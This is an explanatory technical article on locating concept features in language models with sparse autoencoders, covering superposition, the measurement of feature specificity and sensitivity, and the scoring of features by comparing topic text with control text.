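# Locating concept features in language models by their activation on topic-specific text

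## What a feature is and what it means to locate one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It can continue a psalm or describe cell division, which shows that it has learned a good deal about particular subjects. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to find where that knowledge sits in the network and what form it takes. A common method is to give the model text on a single topic, record its internal activity, and pick out the parts that respond strongly to that text and weakly to other text. A researcher who finds a part that responds to verse after verse of scripture may call it the model's religion feature, but it is harder to establish that the name is accurate.

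### Neurons, activations and directions

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which the model converts into a score for every possible next token after the last layer.

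A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. At each token it outputs a single number, called its activation. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces 512 activations per token, which together form a vector, a point in 512-dimensional space.

A direction in that space specifies the proportions in which to combine the neurons. A single neuron is the special case where every other neuron's proportion is zero. The dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, measures how far a vector points along a direction. In interpretability, a feature is a direction that is a candidate for representing one thing. It is only a candidate because every direction yields a number at every token, and most directions don't correspond to anything people can recognize.

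### Why one neuron can fire on unrelated things

Concepts are hard to locate in single neurons, the obvious place to look, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who tested that model only on Korean text would see the neuron fire and might wrongly conclude that it was specific to Korean.

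The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied the idea in very small networks, where polysemantic neurons formed. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning only a few features are present in any one piece of text.

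In an invented example, a layer of two neurons represents three features: religion, with direction (0.6, 0.8); biology, with direction (0.8, −0.6); and computer code, with direction (−1, 0). A passage with religion at strength 5 sets the neurons to (3, 4), and one with biology at strength 5 sets them to (4, −3). Neuron 1 activates for both, so it would look polysemantic on its own. The dot product with the religion direction distinguishes the passages, since it is 5 for the religious one and 0 for the biological one.

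Three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions, so there is a price. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form. If the features have true strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_1, \mathbf{d}_2, \dots$ of length 1, then reading along direction $i$ yields

$$s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\, s_j .$$

The sum is cross-talk from the other features present. In the example, the religion and code directions have a dot product of −0.6. If a Bible verse appears inside a program and both features have strength 5, the religion reading is 5 − (0.6 × 5) = 2. Such errors have little effect on the model's overall performance as long as few texts combine scripture with source code.

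Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, though, and superposition is only one hypothesis about its cause. Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without superposition. Suppose four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in one situation and about 0.7 if it fires in two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though no features overlap. Features can also be at right angles to one another and still not line up with the neurons, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

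Researchers now disagree about how many neurons in current models are polysemantic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main function. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. On this view, most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are responding to extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one function. A companion study of another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the model's expert blocks raised its prediction loss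 by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, but some were polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons at each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. That is a fair complaint against generalising from one model. It does not bear directly on how many jobs each neuron has.

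The dispute over whether neurons are good units matters less for locating a topic's feature than it might seem, because a researcher can search among learned directions if neurons prove unsuitable. With either kind of unit, the researcher still has to decide what its activation on the topic text means.

### The sparse autoencoder

In the invented example the three directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them, and the researcher has only a great many activation vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of directions from those vectors. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it rests on two formulas. One says what the autoencoder is trying to achieve:

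$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations at one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant baseline (the bias), $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, the amount of that direction in the mixture. The other formula, the encoder, computes those amounts:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

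The encoder subtracts a baseline $\mathbf{b}_d$, which equals $\mathbf{b}$ in this design, and takes the dot product of the result with each feature's row in the learned matrix $W_e$. It then adds an offset from $\mathbf{b}_e$ that makes the feature easier or harder to activate. ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero.

With the baselines and offsets at zero, and the three directions from above as the rows of $W_e$, the encoder gives these results:

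| Content of the text | Neurons 1 and 2 | Religion | Biology | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion at 5 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology at 5 | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Code at 5 | (−5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Religion at 5 and code at 5 | (−2, 4) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

For the first row, the biology reading is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, and the code reading is −3, which ReLU sets to zero. Adding the directions together in these amounts restores the neuron values exactly in the first three rows. In the last row it gives (−0.8, 1.6) instead of (−2, 4), so the encoder detects both topics but underestimates how strongly each is present.

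Training adjusts the directions, the encoder and the biases to keep both the reconstruction error and a penalty on the sum of the feature activations low. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few features. For example, the vector (3, 4) equals 5 parts religion, but it also equals 8 parts religion plus 4 parts biology plus 5 parts code. Both descriptions rebuild the vector exactly, but the activations sum to 5 in the first and 17 in the second, so the penalty steers training toward the first.

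Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

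What it means for a feature to "fire" depends on the autoencoder's design. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the ReLU design with a later one, Top-K, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and sets the rest to zero. In a Top-K autoencoder, a religion feature can match a passage quite well and still have an activation of zero because other features scored higher.

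An autoencoder is trained without labels such as "religion" or "biology". It produces a numbered list of directions, which people or other models name afterwards. Other lists are also possible. Zhao notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if religious ideas appeared only in archaic English in a model's training data, an autoencoder would have no basis for giving the ideas and the archaic English separate directions.

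### Starting from the feature, starting from the topic

Researchers can match features to concepts in two ways. They can start with a feature and look for what the texts that activate it have in common, or start with a topic and look for the features that texts about it activate. Zhang and colleagues call the first procedure neuron interpretation and the second concept learning, and they show that the two can disagree. In their example, a search for tigers finds three units, one of which also fires on cars. The search is right to include that unit, because it fires on tigers, but "tiger" would be the wrong description of what it fires on.

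They also measured the mismatch for spelling categories, such as "tokens that begin with b", on 36 sparse autoencoders for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with that letter. That feature roughly matched the category in only 5 percent of the autoencoder-letter pairs. The feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and they concluded that the autoencoders had learned something closer to "this letter near the start". When they went from a human category to its feature and then from that feature back to a category, they got the original category 0.3 percent of the time. These figures do not carry over to topics such as religion, because spelling is a narrow test and requiring an exact return is strict. But they do show that a search can meet its own criterion and still find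 a feature for a neighbouring concept.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of sparse autoencoders, similarly distinguishes tasks in which the concept is an input, known beforehand, from tasks in which it is an output. It holds that sparse autoencoders are strongest at discovering concepts nobody had specified, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Searching with topic text starts from a known concept, so the success of sparse autoencoders at discovery is not evidence that such a search will work.

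### From "fires on the topic" to "represents the topic"

Inferring what a feature represents from what activates it has a precedent in brain research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes the problem of reverse inference. A brain region that is active during one mental task is usually active during others too, so its activity does not reveal which task is under way. Inferring that a feature represents a topic T from its activation on text about T requires five premises.

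1. The feature fires on most text about T.
2. It fires on little else.
3. It tracks the concept T, and not a word, a format or a source that tends to come with T.
4. The examples that the researcher inspected are representative of everything the feature fires on.
5. The model uses the feature in producing its output.

They call for different kinds of evidence, and the tests of each follow in turn.

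A feature is sensitive to T if it fires on most text about T, and specific to T if it fires on little else. Both can be measured by counting, given a way to decide which texts are about T. Bricken and colleagues checked both for features such as those for Arabic script and DNA sequences, which a simple program can recognise from the characters alone. Few topics can be recognised so easily. A feature can also have low sensitivity because several narrower features share the topic between them, which isn't a fault in the model.

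Showing that a feature tracks the concept is harder, because a feature that tracks a different concept can also produce good counts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John", both when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A search that used questions about the Gospels as topic text could easily select this neuron and label it a religion feature. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as the set of its instances, and under that definition perfect counts over all possible text would be enough to show that a feature tracks the concept. In practice, counts come from a sample, and the error won't show up in them if the control text never mentions a John.

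The worry about representative examples arises because researchers usually judge a feature by the passages on which it fires most strongly. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely a description fits its activation. They also found that the model depends more on strong activations, which is a good reason to examine them. But a label that fits the strongest activations may not fit the many weaker ones.

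A sparse autoencoder learns only from a model's activations, not from what the model does with them. Its features could therefore reflect structure in the text and have no bearing on how the network functions, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Meloux and colleagues point to work in which sparse autoencoders yielded plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have not been trained and so have no concept of religion. To show that a trained model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

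## How reliably a feature fires on its topic: specificity and sensitivity

The first two premises concern a feature's sensitivity and specificity. Turner, Jermyn and Batson define both as probabilities in a 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, then

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{topic present} \mid \text{feature fires})$$

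$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{topic present})$$

Suppose 1,000 tokens in a million-token text belong to religious passages. A feature that fires on 100 of those tokens and nowhere else has a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of 10 percent. A feature that fires on all 1,000 and on 9,000 other tokens has a specificity of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 100 percent.

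In medicine, "specificity" has a different meaning. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines it as the share of people without a condition who correctly test negative. Medical researchers call the quantity defined above positive predictive value, and statisticians call it precision. The two measures differ widely for rare topics. The feature that fires on 9,000 wrong tokens does not fire on the other 990,000 non-religious ones, so its medical specificity is 99.1 percent, but nine in ten of its firings are mistakes.

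Precision also depends on how common the topic is in the test text. Suppose a researcher tries the same feature on equal amounts of religious and other text, and it again fires on all of the religious tokens and 0.9 percent of the others. About 99 percent of its firings are now on religious text, though the feature hasn't changed. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test text was on the topic.

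### Four contexts that a program can recognise

Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study of a one-layer model is still the clearest test of whether a feature fires where it should. To keep human judgement out of the counting, they chose four contexts that a short program can recognise: Arabic script; Hebrew script; DNA sequences written in the letters A, T, C and G; and base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and the symbols + and /. For each context, they focused on the most active feature in their main dictionary.

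Their program, which they call a proxy, gives a string of text $s$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the string is more probable in the context than in the dataset as a whole. They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string, and $P(s \mid \text{DNA})$ by treating DNA as random letters, each with a probability of 1/4.

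If the string AGTGCC consists of two tokens, AGT and GCC, and each makes up one in a million tokens of the dataset, then $P(s)$ is one in a trillion. Under the DNA hypothesis, the six letters have a probability of (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096. The ratio of this probability to $P(s)$ is about 244 million, and its natural logarithm is about 19, so the proxy marks the string as DNA. Bricken and colleagues always scored at least two tokens together for DNA, because a single token such as CAT could also be an English word.

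The base64 proxy works the same way, with 64 equally likely characters and a probability of one in ten billion for any other character. For the two scripts, they used Bayes' rule, which reduces the ratio to $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})$. The numerator is 1 if every character in the string is in the Arabic ranges of Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters. Otherwise, it is one in ten billion. A feature's activation at a token can depend on the text before it, so they scored several strings ending at that token and kept the highest score.

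Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the model's training data, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires. That share rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. Weak activations matter less because in a one-layer model a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text.

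### From enrichment to sensitivity

Dividing 81 percent by 0.13 percent gives 623, so Arabic script is roughly 620 times as common where the feature fires as it is in the dataset overall. That is a striking figure, but on its own it says nothing about how much Arabic text the feature misses. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{specificity}}{P(\text{topic present})} \times P(\text{feature fires}) \approx 623 \times P(\text{feature fires})$$

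Assume, for illustration, that the feature fires on 0.1 percent of all tokens. In a million tokens the counts would be as follows.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 810 | 490 | 1,300 |
| Other text | 190 | 998,510 | 998,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sensitivity is then 810 out of 1,300, or 62 percent. With a firing rate of 0.05 percent it would be 31 percent, and with a rate of about 0.16 percent the feature would fire on every Arabic token. The enrichment is 620-fold in all three cases. A feature that "fires hundreds of times more often on scripture" could therefore still miss most scripture.

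The Arabic feature misses some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. The feature then typically fires only on the second token, and another feature fires on the first.

Bricken and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between a feature's activation and its proxy to summarise specificity and sensitivity in a single number. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlations were 0.74 for Arabic (over 40 million tokens), 0.80 for DNA, 0.38 for base64 and 0.55 for Hebrew.

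If activation were only on or off, the correlation for a rare topic would be close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity. The table's figures, 81 and 62 percent, would give 0.71. But activations also vary in strength, which lowers the correlation even for a flawless detector. If a feature fired on every token of a rare topic and on no others, at strengths spread evenly between zero and its maximum, its correlation with a yes-or-no proxy would be about 0.87. The correlations of 0.74 and 0.80 are high compared with that figure.

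A low correlation can also result from a flawed proxy. The base64 proxy is too broad because it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F. The model has a separate feature for those strings, so the base64 feature correctly doesn't fire on them, but this lowers its correlation with the proxy. Part of the shortfall does come from the feature missing some base64 text. It doesn't fire on single digits inside base64, which is one of the ways this dictionary splits base64 among three features.

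The DNA proxy has the opposite defect. It misses the triplets "TGG AGT" because of the space between them, but the feature fires on them. The feature also fires on the opening of "5'-TCT", where the characters before the hyphen aren't DNA but indicate that DNA follows. When Bricken and colleagues checked a sample of disagreements, the feature was indicating DNA in all but two of them. In one case the proxy was right and the feature began firing one token late. They concluded that the feature detected DNA better than the proxy did.

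For Hebrew, the proxy counts spaces and punctuation as non-Hebrew even in the middle of a Hebrew sentence, so some apparent false alarms aren't errors by the feature. But the feature also fires weakly on other non-Latin scripts, and another feature fires instead on the token that begins most split Hebrew characters. The correlation of 0.55 therefore reflects both errors in the proxy and flaws in the feature, and separating them requires reading the cases where the proxy and the feature disagree.

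### What the features do, and whether they are neurons

To find out whether the features affect what the model writes, Bricken and colleagues computed each feature's logit weights, which measure how much it raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. In a one-layer model, these follow almost directly from the feature's direction and the weights between the MLP and the output. The Arabic feature's logit weights are near zero for most tokens and much higher for a small, separate group made up of Arabic characters and tokens that help spell them. The DNA feature most strongly promotes combinations such as AGT and GCC.

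The base64 feature shows no such clear gap between the tokens it promotes and the rest. Bricken and colleagues explain this using the example of the token "fr", which appears in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French. Almost any short run of Latin letters has other uses, so it makes sense for the model to promote these tokens by varying amounts.

Logit weights could still overstate a feature's influence, such as when the feature fires only where something else has already ruled out the tokens it promotes. Ablation tests this on real text. Bricken and colleagues ran the model as far as the MLP, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution at every token (replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\mathbf{d}_i$), and then ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and more so where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became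 more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. On the "5'-" notation, removing the DNA feature worsened the prediction of the sequence that followed, which is good evidence that the feature's firing there was not an error.

They also gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation, and held the Arabic feature at the highest activation they had observed. The model then generated text that matched the feature's label.

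Two comparisons checked whether the autoencoder had found anything a simpler search would have missed. The first compared the feature with the neuron whose activation correlated best with it. The second used another model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, and its separately trained autoencoder.

| Context | What the best-matching neuron responds to | Correlation with the best-matching feature in the second model |
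|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | A mixture of non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | Mostly other text, with a tiny share of DNA | 0.92 |
| base64 | base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | The same mixed-language neuron as for Arabic | 0.92 |

No single neuron could have replaced these features. The base64 feature's correlation with its most similar neuron was only 0.18, and the Hebrew feature's was 0.1. At least 27 neurons contribute appreciably to the Arabic feature. Across the 20 examples that most strongly activated each of the model's 512 neurons, Arabic script appeared only once.

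The matches in the second model were unusually close. The median correlation between a feature and its best counterpart was 0.72 across the whole dictionary. A close match rules out the possibility that the feature is an accident of one training run. It is weaker evidence that the feature comes from the model rather than the data, because both models learned from the same text. Bricken and colleagues tested that separately with a control model whose weights were shuffled.

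The evidence for these four features is thorough, but the features are not typical. Bricken and colleagues say that they "cherry-picked" them because they are easy to analyse. Their example of a harder case is text about fantasy games, for which nobody can write a simple formula. Religion and biology are hard for the same reason. The four contexts show that a feature can be a good detector, but we can't tell from them how often that happens.

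### Topics with fuzzy edges

Turner and colleagues tried to measure sensitivity for broader topics by using a language model as the proxy. They took features from Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic had presented as clear examples, with labels such as "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "popular tourist attractions". For each topic, a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the relevance of 160,000 passages of 128 tokens each on a scale from 0 to 10. Different versions of Claude mostly gave similar ratings, and spot checks by people agreed with them.

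The features did not fire on most passages where their topic was present, even though a single active token anywhere in the passage counted as firing. For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage rated 10 for relevance, about proteins that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat rated 9.

When Turner and colleagues ranked every feature by how many highly relevant passages it fired on, the three they had started from came in the top 0.1 to 10 percent. In a dictionary of a million or more features, that still puts many ahead of them, but the highest-ranked features weren't obviously better candidates. The most responsive feature for brain sciences seemed to fire on descriptions of experiments with human subjects, whether or not they involved brains. For transit infrastructure, it was unclear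 what the most responsive feature represented.

When the feature doesn't fire on text about brain science, it is hard to know why. The feature may be an unreliable detector of the topic, or it may reliably detect something narrower than the label "brain sciences" suggests. A test that starts from a label can't distinguish a bad label from a bad feature. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that several features share each topic, though this did not clearly account for all the failures to fire.

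### Testing a feature on new text like its own examples

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this by ignoring the label and asking whether a feature fires on new text that resembles the text it already fires on. For each feature, they searched 2 million tokens and collected 15 short examples, each containing an activating token and the ten tokens on either side. Ten were the feature's strongest activations, and they sampled the other five, favouring stronger ones.

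They then showed the examples to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied in the same ways. If a feature's examples all mention watermelon in different settings, the model should write about watermelon in new settings. The feature's sensitivity score is the fraction of about ten new texts on which it fires. Adding a written description of the feature to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general. This is consistent with what Turner and colleagues had encountered.

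Their most detailed results concern an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested scored well. To see whether features that look meaningful are also reliable, they compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description of it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

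Tian and colleagues report that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity. The proportion is 6 percent. A researcher who looked only at the activating examples could not tell which features these are.

A low score might mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations. To check, human raters compared 102 texts with the examples for a feature, without knowing where each text came from. Sixty-two were generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire. The raters called 79 percent of these "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83 percent for 24 texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". The 16 texts written for some other feature received only "weakly related" or "unrelated" ratings. The samples are small and one of the raters was an author, but the failures seem to come mostly from the features.

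Eight highly interpretable features scored zero. Three of them may have done so because the new texts put the crucial word at the very start, with no earlier context for the feature to respond to. In general, features failed more often when little text came before the crucial word.

The score is also narrower than a topic search requires, because it estimates the probability that a feature fires on text like its own examples rather than on text about the topic. A feature that fires only on the Gospels could get a perfect score, since all the new texts would imitate the Gospels, and still not fire on the Quran. A high score shows that a feature fires consistently, but testing whether it covers the topic requires topic text chosen independently of the feature.

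### Larger dictionaries and more active features

Researchers enlarge dictionaries to find more specific features, but Tian and colleagues found that features in larger dictionaries fire less reliably on average. In Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. The decline persisted when the team adjusted for how often features fire. It also appeared in seven other sets of smaller autoencoders, each with a different design, including one meant to solve problems that come with size.

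The figures probably overstate how well the largest dictionaries perform. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples, and features that stopped firing on their own examples when those were shortened. This excluded 51 percent of the features they sampled at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger one. The remaining features tend to be common ones that need little context. A topic feature whose activation builds up over a long passage of scripture, for example, could be excluded.

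A more recent experiment puts the blame elsewhere. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features at each token, on paraphrases. If a feature fires on a text, does it still fire when the same meaning comes in other words? They trained autoencoders on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three limits on the number of active features. For rare features, which they define as those that fire on between 0.5 and 5 percent of inputs, the averages were:

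| What varied | Settings | Average sensitivity to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active features | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Dictionary size | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Size made almost no difference, but letting more features fire made rare features much less reliable, because with a high limit many of the features that fire rank only just above the cutoff. In one case, the limit was 128 and a feature ranked 128th, then fell to 155th when the sentence was paraphrased with its content unchanged. Features closest to the cutoff stopped firing 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it.

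This conflicts with Tian and colleagues on both counts. They found that larger dictionaries did worse even when the number of active features stayed near 80, and that more active features went with higher sensitivity at a given dictionary size. The difference may come from which firings each study counted. Tian and colleagues built their tests largely from a feature's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every firing, including the marginal ones that a higher limit allows. Huang and colleagues also averaged all the tokens of a text into one vector before checking which features fired, although their autoencoders were trained mainly on single tokens. Their largest GPT-2 dictionary was also small compared with those in Gemma Scope. On the larger model Gemma-2-9B, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features with the limit fixed at 64 lowered the figure from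 0.672 to 0.647, so dictionary size may have some effect.

A feature that fires weakly on one religious passage may not fire at all on a paraphrase of it. Researchers can check this with little effort by running the model on a few paraphrases of the topic text.

Reliability is easier to judge when the true features are known. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 features they had defined, each a direction, some of them correlated and some nested as "dog" is within "animal". They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on these activations and scored each learned feature as a detector of the closest true feature. None of the designs scored perfectly, even though the scoring used no proxies, raters or labels, so vague topics and clumsy labels are not the only causes of unreliable firing. Precision and recall also traded off against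 each other, depending on how many features the autoencoder allowed to be active, so a high score on one can come from a training setting that lowered the other.

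## Searching for a feature by comparing topic text with control text

An autoencoder's features come without labels, so a researcher who wants a feature for biology has to find candidates before measuring their specificity and sensitivity. Researchers usually look for the features whose activation differs most between topic text and control text.

### The search step by step

1. Collect passages on the topic and control passages, and set some of each aside.
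2. Run the model on the rest and record every feature's activation at every token.
3. For each feature, combine its activations across a passage into one number, usually the mean or the maximum.
4. Score each feature on how well this number separates topic passages from control passages.
5. Rank the features by score and keep the best as candidates.
6. Score the candidates again on the passages set aside in step 1.

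Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) ran such a search for biology in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Their topic text was the textbook *Concepts of Biology*, and their controls were one textbook on world history and one on geology. From a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, they shortlisted those that were clearly present in the biology book, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular chapters. The shortlist was deliberately broad, since many of the features active on any book respond to punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase. They then compared each shortlisted feature's biology passages with its control passages, and kept the feature only if its supposed concept was visible in the text, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

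### Combining the tokens of a passage

Padding tokens should be left out of the comparison. Software that processes several passages together adds these meaningless tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. If the topic passages are shorter than the controls, a feature that fires on padding will look like a topic feature.

The first token often causes problems too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines the extremely large values that many models produce at a few positions. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, 97 percent of the variation in activations lies along a single direction, and leaving out the first position reduces this to 3 percent. The same step barely helps in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the figure stays at 99.7 percent.

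Whether to use a feature's mean or maximum activation over a passage depends on how the feature fires. For example, if one feature has an activation of 10 on a single token in a 100-token passage and another has an activation of 0.2 on every token, the second has the higher mean (0.2 versus 0.1), but the first has the higher maximum (10 versus 0.2). The mean suits context features, which fire on most tokens of one kind of text, while the maximum suits features that fire on a few words characteristic of the topic.

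The maximum tends to be higher in long passages because they give a feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on 1 percent of tokens will fire at least once in 63 percent of 100-token passages and in 98 percent of 400-token passages. Cutting all the passages to the same length removes this advantage. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a length of 64 tokens in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

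No method has worked best in every experiment. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content. The maximum worked best for the social and governance tasks, but using only the last token, which the model processes with all the earlier text as context, worked best for the environmental one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons. However, the researchers had fitted their directions to last tokens, which put the maximum at a disadvantage that would not arise with a sparse autoencoder's features.

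### Scoring the features

The simplest score is the difference in firing frequency: the share of topic tokens or passages on which a feature fires, minus the share of control ones. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, used raw token counts, which works when the two bodies of text are about the same size. They combined this with an activation ratio. If $A_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s activations over all tokens in a body of text, the ratio is

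$$\rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{topic})}{A_i(\text{control}) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two scores correct each other's faults, as three invented features show. Assume that every firing has a strength of 1.

| Feature | Firings on topic text | Firings on control text | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common everywhere | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |
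| Typical of the topic | 9,000 | 300 | 8,700 | 30 |
| Almost never fires | 3 | 0 | 3 | Enormous |

Ranking by difference alone would put the common feature first, while ranking by ratio alone would put the nearly inactive one first. Ashuach and colleagues took the features with the largest differences and then dropped those with low ratios, which in this example would leave the useful feature. They were looking for virology features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from models.

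A third score is the difference of means, $\bar{a}_i^{\,T} - \bar{a}_i^{\,C}$, where $\bar{a}_i^{\,T}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{\,C}$ are feature $i$'s average passage-level activations on topic and control text. It favours features whose activations run on a large scale. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing by the typical spread within each group:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,T} - \bar{a}_i^{\,C}}{s_i}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{(n_T - 1)(s_i^T)^2 + (n_C - 1)(s_i^C)^2}{n_T + n_C - 2}$$

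Here $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of passages, and $s_i^T$ and $s_i^C$ are the standard deviations. If a feature averages 3 on topic passages and 1 on controls, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, then $d = 1$.

By convention, researchers call a d of 0.8 or more a large effect, but topic and control activations can still overlap considerably at that level. If the activations followed bell curves, a d of 1 would mean that a random topic passage had a higher activation than a random control passage 76 percent of the time. This probability, called the AUC (area under the ROC curve), can also be used as a score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When Ma and colleagues searched for features of step-by-step reasoning, the average d of the 100 best features in their main experiments was between 0.675 and 1.043, corresponding to an AUC of very roughly 0.68 to 0.77.

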